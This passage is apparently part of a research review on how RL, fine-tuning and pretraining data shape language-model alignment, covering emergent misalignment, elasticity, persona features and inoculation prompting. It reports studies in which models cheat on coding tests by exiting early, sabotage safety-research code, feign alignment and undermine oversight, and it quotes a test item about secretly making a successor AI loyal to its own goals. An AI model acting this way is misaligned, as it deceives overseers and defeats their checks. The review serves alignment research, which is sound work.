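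A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, to simplify logical circuits. SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time. At the four levels where this took too many tokens, the SFT model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at these levels within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid macro. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a macro that training had never required. The researchers disguised the names of the gates to make remembered rules less useful, but Qwen's pretraining data must have included a lot of logic, so this result is weaker evidence of a new strategy than the result from the invented language.

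### How much RL counts as heavy

None of these studies identifies an amount of RL at which selection becomes construction. The number of steps is a poor measure because steps differ in how many answers they use. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports a sudden improvement near step 200, while macros took thousands of iterations to appear and Yue and colleagues found coverage still falling at step 450. Compute is also an imperfect measure. In the chess study, the best share of compute to give RL rose with the total budget, from 5 to 32 percent for the smallest models in that comparison, yet pass@16 barely changed in the larger models.

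A strategy can also seem to appear suddenly in a graph when selection for it has been equally strong throughout training. Suppose a strategy starts in one in a million samples and has a constant advantage over everything else. Under the replicator equation, it takes about as long to rise from one in a million to one in a thousand as from one in a thousand to one half. A researcher who draws 100 samples at each checkpoint will probably see nothing during the first period and rapid growth late in the second.

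Whether a model learns new strategies therefore depends on more than the amount of RL. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions only when the rewarded tasks required it, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model found macros only after suitable pretraining. A more defensible version of the third view is that long training can produce new strategies when the model can earn rewards on the way to them. Researchers could test this by running RL for several lengths of time from the same base model, with and without intermediate tasks, and recording when each new strategy first appears.

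### Reasoning that becomes less human-like

People who argue that heavy RL has distinctive effects also point to the reasoning that models write before they answer. With enough RL, this reasoning can become hard for people to follow or stop matching what the model does. They argue that if RL only chose among human-like characters, the reasoning should still read like something a person would write. A reward for the final answer does not depend on whether the reasoning is readable.

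One familiar example is reasoning that switches between languages, which Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) mention in connection with DeepSeek-R1 in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. Their experiments concern faithfulness, or whether the reasoning agrees with the final choice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play chess and explain its thinking in words. When SFT had taught the model to name the best move immediately, RL produced strong play but reasoning that was inconsistent with its chosen move. When SFT had taught it to predict a sequence of good moves, RL produced comparable play with faithful reasoning.

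This is a problem for any explanation based only on the amount of RL, because the difference came from a change in the earlier training data. Unfaithful reasoning can also be readable, so it is not evidence that a model has stopped writing like a person.

Even reasoning that nobody can read would be ambiguous evidence for the third view. Base models have seen private notes full of abbreviations and bilingual people switching languages mid-sentence, so RL might only have made that kind of text more common. The wording may also drift because it has no effect on the reward, while the underlying method stays conventional. In that case, strange text would show only that nothing in training constrained the style. Readable reasoning is no better as evidence against the view, since a developer can reward readability directly or fine-tune on tidied examples.

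Whether a model's reasoning is legible is a separate question from whether it is novel. The chess models of Shen and colleagues reasoned in lists of moves from the start because SFT had taught them to, and the lists came from a model trained on human games.

A better test would give the same problems to the base model and to a series of RL checkpoints, and measure how often strange passages occur in each. Researchers could then replace those passages with plain paraphrases and let the model continue. If accuracy fell, the unusual wording probably helped the model more than ordinary language did. If accuracy stayed the same, the wording was probably a side effect. Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model because it requires the base model and the intermediate checkpoints.

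## Whether pretraining shows through after fine-tuning

If pretraining data largely determines what a model keeps, changing that data should change the finished model even when the fine-tuning stays the same. Some researchers also claim that fine-tuned models drift back towards their earlier behaviour when training continues. Pretraining data could have this influence even if models don't drift back, because a habit from pretraining might last until fine-tuning removed it and then never return.

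### Descriptions of AI in the pretraining data

Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI systems to training data, so that the assistant has better characters to draw on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a similar idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI removed by a keyword filter. Others had ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly when the stakes are high. These documents made up about 1 percent of the text.

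The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. After testing the base models, the researchers gave every model the same SFT, on about 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training.

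The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the questions the documents covered. The prompts told the models they were AI systems.

| Change to the pretraining data | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
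| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |

Adding examples of good behaviour throughout pretraining lowered the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action by about 36 percentage points, and 29 of those points remained after fine-tuning. Under other system prompts, or none, the remaining gap was 22 to 26 points. On questions that the documents had not covered, the fine-tuned models chose the misaligned action 39 percent of the time with ordinary pretraining data and 10 percent with the good examples.

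Adding examples of bad behaviour throughout pretraining made the base model worse, but after fine-tuning it did better than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to target. When the examples appeared only in midtraining, the fine-tuned model remained worse than the ordinary one. Pretraining data therefore affected the finished models, but the base model's score did not reliably predict whether the finished model would be better or worse.

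Each condition had only one training run, at a cost of about $35,000, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The ordinary model was also the most likely to favour an option because of its position. The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent. Part of the ordinary model's high score may therefore come from this bias rather than a preference for misaligned actions.

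### What fine-tuning removed

Before fine-tuning, the model with good examples scored lower than the ordinary one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences in personality, but another effect of the same documents mostly survived.

The content of the fine-tuning data may explain the contrast. Its safety examples mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, while the test covered topics such as deception and power-seeking, so the differences on the test may have survived because little in the data counteracted them. The study also had no RL stage. A released version of Olmo 3 7B scored 13.6 percent on the same questions, almost as low as the model with good examples, so a different training recipe can reach a similar result without these documents.

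The result also only partly supports the persona account, which suggests that any convincing portrayal of a good AI should help. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI companions, and this helped much less than documents about high-stakes dilemmas. The dilemma documents may have taught the models what AI systems do in particular situations without giving them a better character overall. Or models of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a question about sabotage.

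Good examples in pretraining did not protect the models from later harmful training either. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four main models showed emergent misalignment, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

### Safety data introduced at different times

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, edited pretraining data differently. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals, and in some runs marked harmful text with a tag. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model's training data included the edited documents from the start. Two others trained only on safe text until the edited documents were added, after 20 percent of pretraining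 for one and 60 percent for the other. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models, and the models that received the edited documents after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were the safest. All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, followed by one pass over grade-school mathematics problems. Harmless training like this can erode a model's refusals. After the mathematics training, the safest models were those that had received the edited documents from the start or after 20 percent of pretraining.

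An earlier start also meant more edited text, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. Quantity cannot explain the results for the base models, though, because the model with the most edited text was not the safest. In both this study and Tice and colleagues' work, removing unwanted material worked less well than showing the model a good response to it.

Effects of pretraining can remain after fine-tuning even when they don't show in a model's ordinary answers. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models pretrained on data in different orders almost never gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning, but they still differed when given prompts designed to elicit such answers. Differences in values between reward models also persisted after training on a large amount of identical preference data.

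### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) were the first to make the stronger claim that further training makes a fine-tuned model revert towards its pretrained behaviour. They call this elasticity. If they are right, pretrained behaviour is an attractor in the sense of a pattern that a model returns to.

Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, a suitable code can store that token in one bit, while a token with a probability of one eighth takes three bits. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore compress it well. They treat training as an attempt to compress several datasets together with limited capacity, in which the largest dataset counts most.

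Suppose the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, and someone adds a small third dataset. According to their theorem, the model's compression of the alignment data then changes about 1,000 times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the pretraining data as the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force.

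The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets at once, but real training uses them one after another, and a network usually fits its most recent data best. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as the main limitation of their theory. And a model that fits the alignment data less well has not necessarily returned to its pretrained behaviour, since its behaviour could have changed in some other way.

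### Experiments that undo alignment

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). The backward direction had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

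A lower loss is only indirect evidence that going back is easier. The loss depends on how far the model is from the target answers and on how inherently predictable those answers are. If earlier checkpoints generated more predictable text, training on it would give a lower loss even without any resistance to alignment.

In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested what they call rebound. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started out better but deteriorated faster, and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model settling near its pretrained state.

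A fast initial fall is not surprising, because an unsafe example is a bigger error for a very safe model and SFT makes a larger correction. But this does not explain why the safer model ended up worse. If training moved models along a single line from unsafe to safe, the safer model would pass through the other model's position on its way down and follow the same path from there. A simple spring would not make the safer model end up worse either, unless it overshot. The additional positive training must have changed something that the safety score did not measure.

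Dataset size matters in the experiments as well as in the theorem. The initial fall was faster in TinyLlama checkpoints with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than in those with 2 trillion, and faster in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 0.5 billion. This is consistent with elasticity, but a larger or better-trained model may simply learn faster from any examples, including unsafe ones.

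### Later tests of elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They again saw rapid reversals, and found them in the other direction too. Models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples lost most of the misbehaviour within a few steps of benign training. In both directions the models moved back towards where they had started, so this result does not show whether models return to pretrained behaviour more readily than to behaviour learned in other earlier training.

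Their theory explains reversals differently. At each token, SFT lowers the model's current predictions and raises the token in the example. The first part of this update pushes against whatever the model now does, and they call its effect on alignment the rebound force. In the simplest case it is

−(share of safe answers) × (concentration of safe answers) + (share of unsafe answers) × (concentration of unsafe answers)

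where concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers are safe, all the safe ones begin with the same token, and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten. The force is then −0.89. If the safe answers were also spread evenly over ten tokens, it would be −0.08, about 11 times weaker.

This formula has no term for the pretrained state. Pretraining still has an indirect influence, because it shapes how an update on one prompt affects another, but the theory explains why alignment is fragile without assuming a pull towards pretraining.

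The formula predicts that narrow alignment data will make safety easier to undo. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared with models that started out equally safe. This also happened when the later training used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety.

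The apparent drift on Alpaca may not be drift on neutral data, because the researchers had also used Alpaca to teach all the models basic instruction-following before the safety training. Training on it again may have brought back behavior from that earlier fine-tuning, not from pretraining. In a separate experiment, they found that models learn faster from data they have seen in an earlier stage, even after other training has cancelled the visible effect of that data.

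The reversals were also incomplete. After unsafe training had returned Gemma's safety score to its original level, the model still assigned the earlier safe answers a higher probability than it had before the safety training. In one run with a long first stage, the probability of each token in those answers was about 40 percent higher on average. Huang and colleagues accept that elasticity may be real but conclude that a pull towards pretraining cannot explain this remaining difference by itself.

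Tice and colleagues found no reversion. They trained their fine-tuned models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed close to where they were after fine-tuning. For the model with bad behaviour added throughout, full reversion would have raised the rate from about 27 to 51 percent. However, the extra tokens came from the midtraining and fine-tuning data, so they may have helped keep the models' behaviour stable.

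Other researchers have built on the elasticity claim without testing it independently. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that reversion comes mainly from training examples that differ greatly from what the aligned model would write. Ordinary overwriting would produce the same pattern, since those examples cause the largest updates.

### A pull towards pretraining or an easy overwrite

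A small, recent change to a network is often easy to overwrite, whatever came before it, so a model can return to its earlier state without being pulled toward it. In most elasticity experiments, the model's state just before alignment was close to its pretrained state, so returning to one also meant returning to the other.

To separate them, researchers could put a long stage of fine-tuning between pretraining and the small change. They would need two models that differ only in their pretraining documents, like those Tice and colleagues released. Suppose that after pretraining, model A makes misaligned choices 10 percent of the time and model B 50 percent. Long fine-tuning takes A to 50 percent and B to 10 percent. Brief fine-tuning, equally long for both models, then brings them to 30 percent. Finally, both continue training on the same unrelated text.

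| Explanation | Model A, from 30% | Model B, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards pretraining | Falls towards 10% | Rises towards 50% |
| Recent change is easy to overwrite | Rises towards 50% | Falls towards 10% |
| The unrelated text favours one answer | Moves the same way as B | Moves the same way as A |

The unrelated text should not come from any earlier stage, or it could bring back behavior learned in that stage, as Alpaca may have done. Researchers should also check how much each brief change shifted the model's probabilities, because two models with the same score can have changed by very different amounts. If neither model drifted, that would be evidence against any general tendency to return to earlier behavior, although reversals under deliberately harmful training would still need an explanation.

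### Why online RL forgets less

The fine-tuning method also affects how much of a model's earlier behaviour survives. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with online RL, in which the model learns from answers it samples during training. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested each model on unrelated tasks it could already do.

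RL improved performance on the new task with little loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar performance on the new task but forgot much more. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a large drop on other tasks. Since both methods can be run with many settings, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. It explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a toy experiment, where measures of how much the weights had changed explained no more than 58 percent.

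The toy task was to label images of handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting was measured by how well it could still do so. SFT taught one arbitrary choice of correct labels, while RL could settle on any of them. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original probabilities and used those for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network caused about as much forgetting as RL. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model learns to give, and online RL usually favours ones it already found likely.

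They explain this with a theorem for right-or-wrong rewards. Under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the always-right policy that is closest to the starting one. In the earlier example, correct answers A and B start at 60 and 30 percent, and a wrong answer C starts at 10 percent. The closest always-right policy gives A 67 percent and B 33 percent, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.11. If SFT examples show only B, the resulting policy is also always right, but its divergence is about 1.20, roughly 11 times as large.

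In practice, RL does not always find the closest policy. The ordinary gradient favours A over B as training proceeds, and the small mathematics models in *Echo Chamber* ended up using one answer format almost exclusively. But even a policy that gave only answer A would have a divergence of about 0.51, less than half that of SFT on B. The theorem also uses KL in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the toy experiment.

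Lai and colleagues proposed that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions. An online method that learned only from correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full RL, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. This is good evidence that RL forgets less because it samples from the model itself, at least for this task and model. It is still unknown whether the result holds for much larger models.

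### What the training method leaves in place

Suppose developers want the apologetic model to restate the user's problem before answering. They could reward restatements in the model's own answers, or train it on examples by writers who restate the problem and never apologise. Both methods could teach the new habit equally well, but the model trained with RL would probably keep apologising, while the one trained on examples would probably stop. If the apologies survived RL, that would be evidence of pretraining's influence, but also that RL changes little beyond what the reward requires.

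A short online RL run may preserve more of the base model than SFT does, so more RL may not always mean less influence from pretraining. A long run can still move the model far from its starting policy, and that distance is a better guide to how much is preserved than the name of the method. Shenfeld and colleagues began with an instruction-tuned Qwen, so the skills that RL preserved could have come from pretraining or from earlier fine-tuning.

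The studies of edited pretraining data and elasticity used SFT and preference training, mostly with answers the model had not written. Online RL might have left more of the pretraining differences in place. But if online RL changes a model less, its effects may also be easier to undo with later training. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with RL and another with SFT until both have the same refusal rate, then training both on the same unrelated text.

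## Which explanation predicts behaviour in new situations

Suppose developers fine-tune two models only on programming requests, and both get identical training scores. If a user then says she is bored, one model could suggest a walk while the other suggests something dangerous.

Reward selection alone doesn't predict behaviour in new situations, because it doesn't distinguish between behaviours that would have scored equally well in training. The same is true of SFT for behaviours that would have matched the examples equally well. A prediction also requires a guess about which computation the training strengthened, as OpenAI made for the spread of goblins to other prompts, or about which traits accompanied high scores, as in the covariance result.

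On the persona account of Marks and colleagues, the pretraining explanation predicts that the model will extend the trained behaviour the way the likely writer of the training answers would.

Suppose that 1 percent of the characters a model might play are malicious. A malicious programmer slips a security flaw into 20 percent of programs, and an ordinary one introduces the same flaw by accident in 1 percent. One flawed program raises the share of malicious characters to about 17 percent, and a second raises it to 80 percent. But if the user asked for the flaw, and both kinds of programmer would comply 90 percent of the time, the share stays at 1 percent. Training on the same code should therefore have different side effects depending on whether the user asked for the flaw.

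### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues found the main test case by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

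In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone therefore isn't enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can also cause misaligned answers on other topics. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice with 168 prompts from outside those topics. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively.

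Some cases fit the persona account less easily. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associated the odd answers with ill intent. That may be right, but few people would have predicted the misalignment beforehand.

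Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, as the persona account would predict, but the upvoted answers also caused some. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also make a model forget its safety training, an effect that doesn't depend on who seems to have written the examples.

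However, forgetting is probably not the main cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made this version and the ordinary one about equally misaligned, even though the version without safety training had no trained refusals to forget.

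### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for changes inside the misaligned models. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and used it to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether doing so caused misalignment.

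Ten features had the largest effects. Wang and colleagues call the most powerful the "toxic persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. A model trained on cartoonishly wrong answers about car repair may therefore be imitating someone who is joking.

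The toxic persona feature was also an early warning sign of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25 percent of the data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This shows what kind of text the features represent, but not that a model pretrained without those stories would lack the features. The model that Tice and colleagues pretrained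 without most discussion of AI still became emergently misaligned, but their filter would have left plenty of text about human villains in the training data.

A researcher who starts with a misaligned model can nearly always find some feature that has changed, but may be describing the result instead of its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by identifying persona directions before any misaligned model existed and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

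Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which summarises work by Runjin Chen and colleagues, predicted the effects of training data before fine-tuning. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from two small chat models. They then searched a large set of real conversations for those that activated a vector most strongly, and fine-tuned models on them. Models trained on the conversations that most activated the sycophancy vector became the most sycophantic. The method still worked after a filter removed examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples, such as requests for romantic roleplay, activated the sycophancy vector without being obviously bad.

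Those predictions could have failed, so they are better evidence for the persona account than most of the cases above. But the vectors came from instruction-tuned models, so they may partly reflect that tuning.

If fine-tuning has only selected a character, a little more training should select another. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such results. It also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

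### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or it could learn to behave badly in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that models learn the general behaviour much more easily. Zhang and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the general solution is more efficient, meaning that it fits the examples with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, meaning that disturbing the weights afterwards harms the fit less.

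The persona account could explain why narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour more broadly. If the model already represents a malicious character, one shift towards that character lowers the error on every training example. A narrow solution needs that shift plus a rule for when to apply it, and learning the rule doesn't lower the error any further.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None of the schedules produced a model that was clearly better aligned and fitted the training data equally well. They tested only one model and one dataset, so a different kind of training might still produce a narrow solution.

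Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning to measure each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

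The link is probably weaker for individual prompts, since Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time. They also reported the network layer that gave the best correlation. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a malicious answer, tended to be closer to three of the four training sets. But the link also appeared with the fourth set, insecure code, where open-ended prompts did not tend to be closer.

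The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as short programs and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. The internal directions linked to misalignment also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

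These results count heavily against the idea that one evil character controls the model's behaviour in every context. A character who gives harmful medical advice would presumably be just as harmful if the same advice appeared in a program. Defenders of the persona explanation could reply that fine-tuning selects different characters for different contexts, but they would have to say in advance which contexts share a character.

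In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made training sets for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write a bad medical critique.

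Shared computation explains this at least as well as character does. Giving medical advice and giving financial advice probably use much of the same computation, whereas summarising uses less of it. A summary also leaves a malicious writer less room to do harm than advice does, which could explain part of the difference.

### When reward does the training

In SFT on bad answers, a model sees complete answers that may carry many clues about their author, whereas in RL the reward is only a number. To test whether RL could also cause broad misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned in many of these runs, and some referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT" in their private reasoning.

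The starting model mattered more here than in SFT. The reward was needed to produce the misalignment, but the same reward made a version of o3-mini without safety training substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. The two versions of GPT-4o had responded to SFT in much the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because it writes the answers that training then reinforces.

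In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a more realistic case than directly rewarding bad advice. They used synthetic documents or prompts to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL in real coding environments where the cheats worked. One cheat was to make the program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass.

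The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had favoured. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their own safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

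Reward selection explains the cheating. If the model had also learned to seek reward, it might explain sabotage that would make cheating harder to detect. It doesn't explain why the model would help a malicious user, since that earned no reward. A character who cheats whenever possible might well commit the sabotage and help the malicious user. However, the synthetic documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misaligned AI, so the study doesn't show that cheating alone would have had the same effect on a model that wasn't trained on them.

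Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model showed more deception, hallucination and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment on their main test. Its toxic persona feature still became more active. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, and a developer could not have predicted from either explanation which result would occur.

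### The same behaviour under a prompt that permits it

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on a behaviour without some of its side effects. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. They remove the instruction when they test or deploy the model.

Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed.

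They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples for insecure code, for cheating and for unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the models were much less misaligned than models trained on the same answers without that sentence. The models trained with the sentence still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code.

The method also works when models are trained with reward. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, a one-line instruction that presented cheating as acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated in over 99 percent of its attempts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the test. Both models exploited the loophole nearly every time when a sentence in the training prompt mentioned it, and almost never when the researchers removed that sentence.

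This result is hard to explain by reward alone. The model cheats and earns the same reward for it with or without the instruction, but its behaviour in other situations differs between the two runs. If reward strengthened cheating regardless of the instruction, both runs should have had the same side effects.

Defenders of reward selection can reply that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the answer, and that the instruction changes this computation. A model that cheats without the instruction has to override the user's wishes, but a model that cheats with it is doing as it was told, so RL strengthens obedience instead. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes the method as changing the association a model learns between prompts and behaviour, so that the flawed reward no longer affects deployment.

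Tan and colleagues' other experiments count against one version of this reply, that the model simply learns to misbehave whenever the extra text is present. They tried a placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it, and another that consisted only of a meaningless trigger. If any consistent addition to the prompt could contain the misbehaviour, both should have worked, but only instructions that described the behaviour did.

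In another experiment, a Qwen model first learned that a character named Bob answers in Spanish. In later training, the instruction "You are Bob." worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character who writes in capitals. The effect of an instruction during training thus depends at least partly on what the model has already learned about it.

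Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. In SFT, the size of the update toward an answer is roughly proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that answer. If a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 1 percent without the instruction and 90 percent with it, the first update is about ten times as large without it (0.99 against 0.10). Anthropic got a similar effect without an instruction by adding the persona vector for a bad trait to the model's activations during training. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training moved the model less in that direction.

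A related explanation may apply to RL. If a model starts out cheating 1 percent of the time, the log-odds of cheating must rise by about 9.2 to reach 99 percent. If a permissive instruction makes it cheat half the time from the start, they must rise by only about 4.6. Reward would then change the model only half as much, which might reduce the side effects even if it implied the same character. Researchers could check this by comparing permissive and neutral instructions that produce the same initial rate of cheating.

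Inoculated models still gave a few misaligned answers, and a short system prompt about writing code could make them broadly misaligned again. The reward explanation can fit all of this, but only if it includes what the model understood about the instruction before being rewarded. A pretrained model gets much of that understanding from pretraining.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

Neither explanation easily accounts for subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. In the original example by Cloud and colleagues, which Askin and colleagues describe, a "teacher" model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to like owls too. In the Anthropic study of cheating, removing the cheating episodes from the training data did not stop a model from learning the wider misbehaviour.

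The trait passes on through the numbers only if the teacher and student share a base model, so the explanation more likely lies in the weights the two models have in common. An advocate of personas could say that the numbers contain subtle clues about their author, but these would have to be clues that only a student with the teacher's base model could use.

Askin and colleagues found the same effect when the student wrote all the text itself and a misaligned teacher only scored the tokens of its answers to harmless requests. With one Llama model, the student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 67.2 percent on average, compared with 83.3 percent for the teacher. With a Qwen model, filtering out misaligned answers before each update made no difference. Reward selection can account for this if the teacher's scores slightly favoured whatever wording was tied to misalignment in the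 shared weights, but no one could have known that in advance from the visible answers.

### The same fine-tuning after different pretraining

Askin and colleagues also gave the same fine-tuning to models with different pretraining. They used a small network and an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, one labelled "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent, trained every model to give aligned answers, and then fine-tuned each on misaligned answers in one topic.

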